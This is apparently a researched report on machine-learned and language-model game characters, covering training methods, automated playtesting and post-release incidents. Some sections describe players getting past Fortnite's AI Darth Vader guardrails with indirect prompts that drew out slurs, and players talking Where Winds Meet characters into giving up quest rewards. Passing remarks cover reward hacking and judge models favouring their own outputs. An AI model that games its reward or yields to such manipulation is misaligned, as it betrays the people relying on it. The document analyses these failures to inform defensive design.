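The reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring attempt A to attempt B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

An attempt has a 50% chance of winning a comparison against one with an equal score, and an 88% chance if it leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores until the preferred attempts are likely to win. After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted over 90% of new ones correctly, provided it reused what the agent had already learned about the game. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

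By the end, the agent reached the chosen pad almost every time, whether it was the left or the right one. The right pad was harder to reach. Without the extra training on the best attempts, the agent got there only about 40% of the time after a day of reinforcement learning. The cause was the second stage, where the 300 tidy examples had made the agent more reliable but less varied. Of the attempts that ended at the right pad, only 1% had begun at the starting points on the right, so in half of all attempts the agent almost never earned a reward.

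The experiment also produced a reward that looked plausible but was wrong. Reward models that didn't reuse the agent's knowledge became less accurate at judging the right pad as they were trained on more comparisons, ending at around 20% accuracy. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to favor short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful attempts had begun.

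A program made all the comparisons using a known rule, and no designer took part. People would be less consistent. Choosing a jump pad is also much simpler than fighting in a team, so the study shows that the procedure can work but not that it would produce a good teammate.

### Players who keep to themselves

The other Microsoft study of *Bleeding Edge*, *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), examined whole matches. It measured how people behaved in about 100,000 games and compared them with an agent trained only to imitate recorded play. A program identified moments when a player had a choice, such as whether to attack a nearby enemy or run away, and recorded what the player did next.

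People playing the same character differed in how readily they fought and how much they explored. Nearly all the AI players ran away, and the researchers couldn't sort them into explorers and non-explorers. The AI players also spent most of their time away from their teammates:

| Character | People: time alone | AI: time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Daemon | 44% | 74% |
| ZeroCool | 31% | 70% |
| Makutu | 35% | 70% |

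Sharma and colleagues conclude that these agents are not aligned with humans, but their test setup explains at least part of the result. Each AI player ran for one minute, starting in the middle of a recorded match. Everyone else on the field kept repeating the last thing they had done in the recording, so a teammate who had been walking forward kept walking forward. Such teammates are hard to cooperate with, and a person might have left them too.

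The finding of uniformity has a different weakness, which is that the study counts 116 runs of a single trained model as 116 players and compares them with 123 people. One model could imitate many kinds of player, though this one evidently didn't. A studio could also train several models, and Sharma and colleagues suggest separating the recordings by style of play and training a different agent on each group.

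### Beatable on purpose

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) set out to train opponents that people would enjoy in *DeepCrawl*, a small turn-based dungeon game for phones. The team found it fairly easy to train enemies that nobody could beat, but these were no fun to play against. They wanted enemies that were credible, meaning they made no baffling moves, but also imperfect, so that the player always had a chance.

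The team rewarded the enemies mostly for winning with as much health left as possible, and didn't try to write imperfection into the reward. Two other choices limited the enemies. In training, they fought an opponent that moved at random, so they never had to learn to defeat a skilled one. In the game, an enemy picks its actions at random according to its network's probabilities, rather than always taking the highest-rated one, so it sometimes makes a mistake. The team created different kinds of enemy by changing their strength and agility before training, and each kind learned tactics that suited it.

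Ten keen players tried the game for about an hour each and rated statements from 1 to 7. They found the enemies smart (5.7 on average), saw few counterintuitive moves (2.0) and thought they could finish the game (5.5). Most of the published averages are only possible with eleven answers, so the reported number of players may be off by one. More importantly, nobody played a version with hand-written enemies, so the test can't show that training made the game better.

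### Adding a habit to a finished agent

Retraining an agent every time a designer changes their mind takes a long time. In *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2021), the same team keeps the trained agent unchanged and trains a small second policy for only the new behavior. A designer can demonstrate that behavior instead of writing a reward for it. The program combines the two policies whenever the agent acts.

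Each policy assigns a probability to every possible action. The team tried four ways of combining them, and the best used entropy, a measure of how undecided a policy is. Here it runs from 0, when the policy is certain of one action, to 1, when it rates all actions equally. If H is the entropy of the new policy, then

combined probability = H × main policy + (1 − H) × new policy

Suppose the guard at the castle gate has learned to challenge visitors 95% of the time and salute them 5% of the time. The designer wants him to salute the lord and trains a small policy for that. When the lord arrives, the new policy gives saluting a probability of 99%, so its entropy is about 0.08. The guard then salutes with a probability of 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.99, or about 91%. When a stranger arrives, the new policy gives each action 50%, so its entropy is 1 and the guard behaves exactly as before.

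The method works only if the new policy is uncertain wherever it has nothing to contribute. A network can be confident and wrong, and it would then take over when it shouldn't. Combining the policies also doesn't guarantee the intended behavior, since the guard still challenges his lord about one time in eleven.

In *DeepCrawl*, training the main policy took about 66 hours and training an addition took about 6. The same addition can serve several characters, so the saving grows with the size of the cast. The team used it for three purposes:

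- **Performance.** An agent with two additions, both about collecting useful objects, won more than 70% of its fights against the original.
- **Style.** A fighter who mixed close and distant attacks learned to prefer close ones. Turning him into an archer worked less well.
- **New features.** After the team added a new object to the game, the combined agent used it properly. An agent retrained from scratch with the old reward ignored it.

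All of this work used small research games, and no players judged the styles. Researchers have since tried a related idea on GT Sophy. Their method plans a short way ahead and adjusts the finished agent's driving, for instance to keep it on the course. According to Sony AI, it needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for a method that trains a correction.

### How common trained agents are

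Published accounts suggest that trained agents are still rare compared with hand-written ones, but none gives a count. Dill wrote in 2013 that very few games used machine learning for their core AI. In 2019, Sestini and colleagues still described hand-crafted design as dominant, and in 2021 they cited a few commercial examples, including the motorcycle game *MotoGP 21* and *Source of Madness*, which used imitation learning to create varied agents.

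The most recent assessment is a passing remark in *A Call for Deeper Collaboration between Robotics and Game Development*, a 2025 paper by Leite, Ahlberg and other researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts and a Swedish university. The paper says that current game AI often relies on predefined scripts or fairly simple decision trees. Because they argue for bringing techniques from robotics into games, the researchers have some reason to stress how simple existing characters are, but their remark agrees with what Rockstar says about the amount of handwork in *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

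GT Sophy is the best-documented trained agent in a game that people could buy in 2025 and 2026. Takuma Seno, an engineer on the project, calls it one of the first of its kind to become a permanent part of a console game. When version 2.0 came out, players could choose between GT Sophy and the older, regular AI in one type of race, while all other events on the same tracks had only the regular AI. But in the paid expansion of December 2025, GT Sophy drives the rival cars in every race.

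Few studios could repeat the project. Sony owned the research laboratory, the studio that made the game, and the thousand consoles the agent practiced on. Racing also provides a measure of an agent's progress at every moment, which playing a shopkeeper or a castle guard doesn't.

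## How do studios find unwanted behavior before release, and who decides what is unwanted?

No score shows whether a game character, such as a castle guard, behaves well, so someone has to watch the character and judge. The best evidence on how developers do this comes from *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020), an interview study from Microsoft Research.

### Interviews with 17 developers

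The researchers interviewed 17 people who create game agents for a living. Seven worked at large studios, four at small independent ones and six at industrial research labs. The studio developers mostly used hand-written controllers. The lab researchers used reinforcement learning and imitation learning on commercial games, but built demonstrations instead of finished products.

The researchers recruited participants by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. The interviews followed a loose set of topics and produced over 21 hours of audio. For the thematic analysis, the researchers labeled words and phrases in the transcripts that described a difficulty, grouped the labels into themes, and continued until further work produced no new themes. The published results cover design, implementation and evaluation.

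Seven participants stressed the designer's control over the agent. Without an engineer's help, one designer at a large studio could do little to a character except change the order of its behaviors. A designer at a lab felt that reinforcement learning put another layer between the designer and the game.

The designer at the large studio also warned that testers could mistake unusual but desirable behavior for a bug, so designers had to play the game themselves, even with a large testing team. This designer's most important criterion was "Is it fun?"

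An engineer on a large online game used to rely on simple automated checks, such as whether a character had jumped since the game started. These checks no longer worked because the current game was too open-ended. A character who never jumps in a level that requires jumping is broken, but in an open world the character may have had no reason to jump.

Numbers could also be misleading during training. The lab designer had learned to suspect reward hacking when the reward was unusually high. Graphs of the reward were useful only when the task was well defined and the reward exactly matched the desired outcome. An engineer at a lab preferred to play against the agent or watch recordings and ask whether it felt fun.

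One participant warned from experience that, without guardrails, agents that copy human players can become toxic. Copying people had improved reviews for a while but made players' feedback worse in the long run. Those agents might therefore have passed a short test.

A sample of 17 can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is. Apart from the point about control, each of these findings comes from one participant. Snowball sampling also tends to reach people who know each other and may share opinions. All 17 participants were engineers or designers, so the study includes one designer's complaint about testers but no tester's view.

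### People playing the game

Human playtesters write down what seems wrong and how to reproduce it, so they can catch faults that nobody specified beforehand. An engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a huge monster placed on a map designed for small creatures. It couldn't reach the player, so it stood still. The game hadn't crashed, but anyone watching could see that the monster looked stupid and the fight was boring. The studio added a script that made the monster back away from the player's hiding place to lure the player out.

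The main drawback is the amount of work. According to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a popular online game may receive hundreds of code changes a day, and each can break something that worked before. Small studios may have no testers, and two of the independent developers in the Microsoft interviews had to test everything themselves.

People also tend to play as the designers expect. Wang and colleagues gave three professional testers ten tasks in each of two commercial online games. They completed every task, but on average saw only 27% of the situations the researchers had defined for the first game and 41% for the second. They found about 18% of the known bugs. The testers were new to both games and trying to finish efficiently, so a team that knew the games would probably have done better.

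### Scripted bots

A scripted bot performs the same actions every time, so it is good for repeating a known test. Some developers in the Microsoft interviews used automation for narrow jobs, such as checking that a new version of the game runs or that creatures can find their way around.

To test a quest, someone reads the design documents, works out which actions complete it, and writes them down as a script. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintaining these scripts takes testers a lot of work because developers of large commercial games may modify hundreds of quests in a week.

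Mu and colleagues point out that a successful script shows that one path through the quest works, not that the whole quest is correct. Suppose the player has to carry a letter to the lord of the castle. A bot that picks up the letter and delivers it will pass the test every time, even if a player who sells the letter on the way can never finish the quest.

Bots miss faults in the map for a similar reason. They usually move along a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that the studio prepares in advance. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) notes that players can move much more freely. A player may accidentally bump into a wall that looks solid and discover that it lets people through, but a bot will never find this fault if its mesh ends at the wall.

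A program can also explore without a fixed route. The developers of the puzzle game *The Witness* built a tool called Walk Monster, which searched the island for places where players could get stuck or weren't meant to go. It worked well with fairly simple rules, but players of that game in effect move in only two dimensions. The search is much harder in games with jumping and climbing.

### Agents trained to explore

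Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts (EA) used reinforcement learning to look for faults in four small test areas. The agent used the same kinds of controls as a human player and had no navigation mesh. It gained reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

In one area, the researchers removed the collision data from a wall so characters could walk through it. A scripted bot took the long way around, while the trained agent learned to go straight through. In another area, the researchers placed five patches that trapped anyone who stepped on them. They marked each agent's position when its time ran out, and all five patches showed up clearly.

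OpenAI's boat went in circles because the agent steering it had no information about the game's purpose, but that same lack is useful in a tester. A human might assume that a wall is solid, but the agent tries to go through it.

The system was also fast, performing about 30,000 actions a second on a handful of machines, which the researchers equate to 3,000 human players each making ten actions a second. The comparison covers only speed, since 3,000 people would also differ in what they thought to try.

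The study shows coverage in heat maps but gives no percentage. The heat maps show a weakness of rewarding agents for progress toward a goal. Early in training, the agents wandered all over the area, but once they had learned the task, they stuck to nearly the shortest route. A studio that ran only the finished agent would see very little of the area.

Another EA study rewards exploration itself. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents together on a map 500 meters long and 500 meters wide, with climbable walls, elevators and difficult jumps. The program stores points about 5 meters apart and counts visits to each. An agent that reaches a point receives

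reward = 0.5 × (1 − number of visits ÷ 500)

The reward is about 0.5 for the first visit to a point, 0.25 for the 250th and zero for the 500th, so the agents have a reason to move on. Each attempt lasts a minute of game time, and new attempts are more likely to start at points that few agents have visited.

The agents covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours, measured against an estimated maximum of 25,000 points. Agents that moved at random, with the same choice of starting points, reached only the easily accessible parts. The trained agents found faults that the researchers had planted and others they hadn't known about:

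| Fault | Planted? | How it showed up |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of wall without collision data | Yes | An agent's path left the permitted area |
| Surfaces that froze the player in place | Yes | Unusually many attempts ended there |
| A gap between two objects, where the physics engine eventually threw a trapped agent into the sky | No | An agent's path left the permitted area |
| A gap between two platforms where agents got stuck | No | Unusually many attempts ended there |
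| A corner that agents could climb instead of taking the elevator | No | A route drawn from the agents' movements bypassed the elevator |

The unplanned faults are the better evidence because nobody had arranged for the agents to find them. But the researchers built the map themselves and didn't compare the agents with human testers. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on another 3D game, in which several cooperating agents achieved higher coverage in less time than a single agent.

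Covering the map helps less when the fault is in a character's behavior. In the ice hockey game *NHL 26*, EA's testers look for tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily, and have to look again whenever the goalie changes. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues trained an agent to score against the goalie one-on-one (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). They limited the agent's reaction speed and smoothed its movements so that a person could copy any trick it found.

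Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same tricks. In 20 separate training runs, nine agents ended up with one kind of shot from one side of the goal, and 11 with a backhand from the other. The researchers therefore trained agents one after another:

1. An agent trains until it scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving.
2. The program records its average shooting position and most common type of shot over 100 goals.
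3. The next agent trains from scratch, but earns nothing for the same type of shot within 2 meters of a recorded position.

Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one computer, and 19 of them produced a strategy good enough to record. When the researchers first showed their results to the development team, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The results show that the agents can find exploits that human testers find, but not whether they can find ones that testers miss. EA hasn't revealed the strategies, because players could use them.

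### Language models as testers

A trained agent needs a suitable reward and often days of practice, while a language model can read a quest's instructions and start playing. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how many known or planted bugs such testers find:

| Study | Games | Best models | Bugs found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, September 2025 | Two commercial online games | GPT-4o | 82% | 30% |
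| Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, April 2026 | 30 small web games | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% with design documents and code, 35% without | Not scored |
| Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, November 2026 | One unreleased role-playing game | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 65% each | 0% and 11% |

The percentages don't show whether testers improved, because each study used different games and different bugs.

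Wang and colleagues worked with the Chinese game company NetEase and took the bugs for their study from six months of the developers' records. Their program treats every crash as a bug. It also checks for a bug when the model makes no progress for 20 actions in a row, or when an action takes far longer than usual. The model found four previously unknown bugs. In one, a task that required the player to defeat six enemies sometimes counted as complete after five.

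Two other automated methods found about 45% of the bugs in this study, and the human testers found the 18% mentioned above. These percentages match the results for the first game, where the model found nine of 11 bugs. For the second game, the paper's tables give different numbers for the bugs found by the other methods and the humans, so it is unclear how many more the model found.

Jiang and colleagues had AI agents build 30 games, then tested how many of 124 confirmed bugs various models could find. One bug lets the player assemble a key from two fragments when it should take three. Another, in the same game, is a bedroom description that mentions a small key in a drawer the player hasn't opened. Claude Opus 4.6 found 60 of the 124 bugs when it could read the design documents and source code, but only 44 when it had to rely on playing. Access to the documents helped every model, since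 a tester who knows what should happen can recognize more departures from it.

The list of 124 bugs came from an AI tester's reports during the games' development. Bugs that AI testing missed aren't on the list, so the true detection rates may be lower.

Maniar and Banatt, who work at Riot Games, used an unpublished game so that the models couldn't have read a walkthrough. They prepared 48 quests or groups of quests, each in two versions, one clean and one with a planted fault. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 faults (65%), GPT-6.1 Sol found 54%, and GPT-6 Luna found 44%. None of Astra's 67 reports proved false, although one remained unresolved. Six of Argon's 56 reports were false. Astra also found 11 bugs that the researchers hadn't planted.

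Such testing is cheap; in a separate experiment, a smaller model completed the game's main story for a median of $0.69 per run. Another model can turn a successful run into a script that plays through the game in less than eight minutes without a language model. This makes scripted bots much less work to write, though someone still has to repeat the process when a change to the game breaks the script.

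The models mostly received information directly from the game's data and gave high-level commands such as "talk to this character", so they could miss faults in menus or controls that a player would notice at once. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models compared, also judged which reports were correct. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that language models may prefer their own outputs when they act as judges. Here, the judge could check each report against the game's code and a list of the planted faults, which leaves less room for favoritism.

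Results are weaker when a model is given only images. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small and by then fairly old model, on 19,738 still images from 41 hours of EA's test recordings. The model flagged about 2,000 images, half of which contained a bug. In a sample of its detections, 47% were error messages printed on the screen, which simpler software could have read.

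The model's overall accuracy was 72%, so it misclassified roughly 5,500 images. At most about 1,000 of these were false alarms, so it probably missed several thousand images with bugs. These counts are rough because the published figures are averages over videos. The model is still useful to a studio that would otherwise never look at the recordings, but the lack of a flag is not evidence that a recording is free of bugs.

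### A fault or a welcome surprise?

An automated tester can establish that an agent reached a place or scored a goal, but someone has to decide whether that was wrong. The same observation can be a fault in one game and a feature in another:

| Observation | A fault if | Welcome if |
|---|---|---|
| A player can climb to a platform without the elevator | The elevator is supposed to be the only way up | The designers want to reward good climbers |
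| One kind of shot nearly always beats the goalie | Anyone can repeat it without effort | It takes great skill to set up |
| An enemy drops a certain item once in 200 fights | A quest requires the item | The item is a rare treasure |

Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate exploits from scoring strategies the designers intended, so an expert has to review the results. Exploits are difficult to define in advance because each looks different, and people often recognize one only after seeing it. The hockey agents, for example, found ways to get the puck into the goal without shooting. The researchers hadn't expected this, and their program at first missed those strategies because it recorded only shots.

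Where a written design exists, people can agree on what counts as a fault. Jiang and colleagues had three professional testers review 378 bug reports made by an AI tester. A valid bug had to be repeatable, come from the game itself, and contradict the design or a clear expectation that the game creates. The testers were instructed to judge "against intended behavior, not preference". They rejected 254 of the reports, about two thirds, and their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

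It is harder to agree on whether emergent behavior is unwanted, because the design documents probably don't mention it. Orkin liked how soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* turned their heads to watch a grenade land, but another developer might have reported it as a distraction.

Designers can settle some cases in advance by marking places or outcomes as forbidden. In the curiosity experiment, Gordillo and colleagues drew a boundary around the playable area and marked two regions inside it that players weren't supposed to reach. The agents reached one, and the program saved the route. The same method would have flagged the *Deus Ex* players who climbed out of the map on a ladder of mines. But it wouldn't have flagged a player who used one to reach a permitted rooftop, and someone would still have had to decide whether to allow that.

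Of the 48 faults that Maniar and Banatt planted, 37 broke a mechanic, the player's progress or the state of the game. The other 11 were design concerns, such as misleading directions or a quest log that gives away a twist. One planted fault was an item that should drop half the time but drops in only 0.5% of fights. The judging model could identify this as a mistake because it had the list of planted faults, which a studio testing a new game would not have. Maniar and Banatt want to automate routine testing so that people have more time for questions of taste.

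In the published accounts, designers or people who know their intentions usually decide what is unwanted. EA's development team reviewed the hockey strategies, and a committee at Sony AI chose which racing agent to enter. But these people can misjudge how behavior will look to others. Bethesda feared that players would mistake its characters' thefts for bugs. An engineer told Jacob and colleagues that when people watching a video of the AI start asking why it did something, the developers know they have to explain it. So when a tester reports behavior the designer wants as a bug, the tester may still be right that it will confuse players. The designer can then keep the behavior and make it easier to understand, for instance by having the character say what he is doing.

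Once someone has decided whether a behavior is unwanted, a studio can save the decision for later tests. In the hockey system, testers can enter strategies they already know and accept, and new agents then earn no reward for them. This keeps the same legitimate shot from appearing in every report, but it could also hide a new exploit that uses the same type of shot from less than 2 meters away.

If the team decides that a strategy is an exploit and changes the goalie, a human tester has to retry the exploit by hand to check that the change worked. Running the search again won't prove it, because two searches of the same version found somewhat different strategies, so an exploit can be missing from the second list by chance. Rerunning the old agent won't prove it either, because even a slight change in the goalie's behavior can make the agent fail without closing the loophole.

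## What happens when players meet the characters?

After release, far more people play a game than tested it, and some of them try to break it. The studio has to find and repair faults while the game is being played. A plague in *World of Warcraft* and a wave of overpowered spaceships in *Elite Dangerous* came from mistakes in ordinary code, which programmers eventually found. *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader was a harder case because a language model produced his speech, and no single piece of faulty code explained what he said.

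### The plague in *World of Warcraft*

*World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game by Blizzard Entertainment, had about 4 million players on September 13, 2005, when an update opened Zul'Gurub, an area for powerful characters. The final enemy there, Hakkar, infected players with Corrupted Blood, a disease that drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the disease to stay in Zul'Gurub, but within hours it had reached the capital cities, where it quickly killed weaker characters and left the streets covered in bones.

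Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, an article in a medical journal, traced the epidemic to features of the game that had been harmless on their own:

1. Players could dismiss a pet, an animal that fights beside them, to save it from dying. The game stored the pet as it was, disease included.
2. Players could travel instantly from a remote area to a city.
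3. Blizzard had made shopkeepers and soldiers very powerful, so that players couldn't go around murdering them.
4. Players with healing powers could bring dead characters back to life.

A player whose pet fell ill during the fight would dismiss it, travel to a city and summon it again, and the pet would infect everyone nearby. The shopkeepers caught the disease too but didn't die, so they kept infecting their customers. Characters who came back to life soon caught it again. Lofgren and Fefferman estimate that each carrier in a city infected about 100 others an hour, but they had few figures to work from, and the true rate isn't public.

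They think the disease might have died out quickly if the shopkeepers hadn't carried it. The shopkeepers' strength was a safeguard, much like the protection of essential characters in *Skyrim*. It had been in the game from the start but did harm only after the disease appeared.

The mistake was small, but Blizzard took days to find it, even though it noticed the deaths almost immediately. Its engineers recall in PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague* that the designers forgot to clear the disease from dismissed pets, and that no code checked for it when a pet came back. The outbreaks seemed random because the disease disappeared once everyone in a city was dead, then came back when someone summoned a sick pet some time after players had returned.

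In GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic*, Jeff Kaplan, then the lead designer, recalls getting a call at two in the morning from a game master, an employee who polices the game. The game master was killing every player in one region to stop an exploit, and Kaplan's first instruction was to stop killing them.

Blizzard tried to quarantine infected players to keep them out of healthy areas. Lofgren and Fefferman explain that this failed because the disease was highly contagious, because Blizzard had no effective way to seal off part of the world, and probably because players resisted. Some players infected themselves on purpose and carried the disease to other cities. Healers rushed to help, which may have prolonged the epidemic by keeping infected characters alive and contagious. Isolating infected players also did not contain the disease in pets that healthy players had in storage.

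Once the engineers understood the cause, they could either search every pet on every server in the world or add code that checked each pet when its owner summoned it. Neither option appealed to them. Lofgren and Fefferman write that the outbreak stopped when Blizzard reset the servers and removed the effect. Blizzard's staff describe a slower end, with numerous hotfixes, several resets, and nearly a month passing before an update made pets immune. The accounts are compatible because a reset could clear existing infections, but a new outbreak could start while pets could still carry the disease out of Zul'Gurub.

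### The guns in *Elite Dangerous*

In May 2016, Frontier Developments released an expansion for its space game *Elite Dangerous*. It let players upgrade their ships' weapons and was meant to make high-ranking computer-controlled pilots harder to beat. Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016) describes complaints that computer-controlled ships then attacked far more often, even when a player carried nothing worth stealing, and could destroy a ship extremely fast.

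Frontier removed almost all the upgrades from these ships before it knew what was wrong. It then announced in its *News NPC AI update* that a networking problem had let the ships combine the properties of different weapons, so that a rail gun, for example, could fire as fast as a pulse laser.

The programmer Mark Allen explained the details in a forum post, which players copied into *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). Each weapon has 40 to 50 numbers, such as its range and rate of fire, and the program keeps a pointer to their location in memory. The program also hands control of a computer-controlled ship from one player's computer to another's, for instance when the first player flies away. After a particular sequence of events during this handover, the pointer led to a different weapon's numbers.

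One part of the program might then treat a rail gun as a "slugshot", a weapon that fires 12 projectiles at once, and order 12 shots. Another part still listed it as a rail gun, so the gun fired 12 rail-gun shots. Often this was only a visual effect, but sometimes all 12 did damage. In Allen's tests, a huge plasma accelerator fired on every frame, many times a second, because the program treated it as a beam laser.

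The game's automatic checks for invalid data missed the fault because the pointer always led to the values of a real weapon. Players' ships never had the fault because a player's computer never hands over control of that player's ship.

In the official forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, players wondered why nobody who tested the expansion before release had reported the fault. A volunteer moderator pointed out that handovers happen only when people play together, so nobody testing alone could have seen it. But another tester had almost always played with others and hadn't noticed any cheating. The moderator also guessed that a late change had introduced the fault.

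A fault in the data looked like inventiveness, as it had with the supposedly cunning characters in *Oblivion*. The AI pilots hadn't designed anything, although Eurogamer's headline said their ships had unintentionally created super weapons. Frontier joked that it didn't suspect a machine uprising and insisted that it had not weakened the AI.

Removing the upgrades helped even before Allen found the cause, because the fault occurred more often when there were more upgraded weapons. An update in early June fixed the fault. It also made top-ranked enemies rarer and stopped some of them from attacking players on their own side, so the faulty weapons had been only part of the problem. Frontier also refunded the insurance costs of everyone who had lost a ship since the expansion came out, so it didn't have to work out which ships the fault had destroyed.

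Allen's fix covered every impossible weapon combination, including those nobody had seen, because the same misdirected pointer caused them all. He still warned players, "I fixed the problem I found, can't promise it's the last one!"

### Darth Vader's first morning

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite*. According to the news report *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, players who find and defeat him can recruit him to their team and talk to him. The game sends a recording of the player's voice to Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which writes a reply. ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 model then speaks the reply in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, whose family had agreed to this.

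Epic had several layers of guardrails, which Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes:

- Google's model has safety settings that developers can adjust.
- Epic wrote instructions for the model. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on topics such as sexual language, politics and negative remarks about people's bodies.
- Filters were supposed to prevent harmful replies and replies that break Epic's rules for players.
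- If a player keeps trying to make Vader break his rules, he leaves the team, and the player can't recruit him again in that session.
- Children can't talk to him without a parent's permission.

Players could also report anything he said. By the account in PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the guardrails failed as follows:

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | Vader becomes available |
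| By 8:30 | A clip of him swearing is circulating |
| About 9:10 | Another clip shows him using a homophobic slur |
| 11:19 | Epic announces a hotfix |

In the first clip, a well-known streamer swore at Vader. He repeated the swear word while scolding her for it, adding, "such vulgarity does not become you". An instruction to keep the conversation clean might lead a model to scold players for swearing. In the second clip, the player asked an indirect question to which the slur was a possible answer. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that players also got him to use racist slurs.

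Epic replied publicly to both clips. It said the swearing "shouldn't happen again". It said that Vader had been responding to a particular prompt in the slur clip, and that a hotfix would stop him from answering that way. Epic didn't explain in either reply what it changed.

### One word or a kind of behavior

A word filter checks each reply against a list before the player hears it. The filter takes minutes to write and is easy to test, but it blocks only the forms on the list. If the list includes the singular but not the plural, the plural gets through, and adding the plural doesn't block the next variation.

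Some of what Vader said on the first day contained no forbidden word at all. One player, who claimed to have asked him about Spanish, got the reply that it was useful for smugglers. Another was standing next to a Jeep that had a commercial license to appear in the game, and Vader advised him to lose interest in it. The table compares these replies with the others:

| What Vader did | Would blocking a word prevent it? |
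|---|---|
| Repeated a swear word while objecting to it | Yes, if the list contains that form |
| Gave a slur as the answer to an indirect question | Yes, but the same trick may work with another word |
| Said a harmless-looking name that sounds obscene aloud | Only if the filter also checks how the text sounds |
| Insulted the speakers of a language | No |
| Talked a player out of liking a sponsor's car | No |

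The offensive replies are alike in their effect on the listener. To prevent them, a studio needs something that judges a reply's meaning in context, such as better training or a second model that checks the first. Any such judge makes mistakes. If it is too lenient, insults get through, and if it is too strict, Vader can't make the threats that are part of his character. Epic would also have to test the fix on many differently worded attempts, since blocking one proves little.

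All the impossible guns came from one misdirected pointer, so Allen could correct the whole class of faults at once. Vader's replies came from a model with no comparable single fault, so a programmer could block the known replies but would not remove the tendency that produced them.

The number of players makes a small failure rate matter. Suppose the guardrails stop all but one in 10,000 attempts to provoke a slur, and each attempt has the same chance of success. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

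1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If each attempt to make a character say something it shouldn't has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63% for 10,000 attempts and over 99% for 50,000. Players of a popular game may make that many attempts in a morning. A single success is enough for a clip, which shows other players what to ask. Game File mentions that a studio could limit the number of questions per player to save money, which would also give players fewer attempts. *Fortnite* didn't appear to set such a limit.

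### Talking a character out of a reward

The next widely played test came in late 2025 with *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game by Everstone Studio and NetEase. Around 190,000 people were playing it at once on the PC store Steam when PC Gamer published *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Writers scripted most of its dialogue, but some characters are marked as AI bots, according to the guide site All Things How. When a player approaches one, a chat window opens, and the player can type or say anything.

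Players predictably did obscene things. One convinced a character that he was going to be a father. PC Gamer had seen nothing as bad as the Vader incident, but its article came out when the game was still new.

Vader's offensive language could embarrass Epic, but the more instructive problem was that the characters in *Where Winds Meet* could give away something of value in the game. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reports that players found they could persuade the characters to hand over the reward for a quest without completing it. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests* compares the trick to social engineering, in which a swindler talks an employee into giving up a password.

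A studio can prevent players from talking a character into breaking the game's rules more reliably than it can prevent bad language. Suppose the castle guard runs on a language model and opens the gate only to visitors with a letter from the lord. If the model decides whether a visitor has a letter, a persuasive visitor can get in without one. If the game's code checks the visitor's belongings instead, the gate stays shut to anyone without a letter, whatever the model writes. The guard may still say that the gate is open, which would confuse the player. The code's check is a context precondition, which Orkin used in *F.E.A.R.*

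But the code can check only what the game records. A quest to comfort a grieving widow gives the code no item to check for, such as a letter, so someone or something has to judge the conversation. A designer can keep the reward small, or have the widow also ask for flowers, which the code can check for.

### Rules for characters that other people make

Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 highlights for Fortnite creators* (2025) announced that Epic would share the technology behind Vader, and what it had learned from him, with people who build their own games inside *Fortnite*. Epic planned to release the tool later that year. The tool, now called "conversations", became available as an experimental feature in April 2026, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026). Creators could try it but couldn't yet publish anything made with it, and TweakTown reports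 that Epic had no date for when they could.

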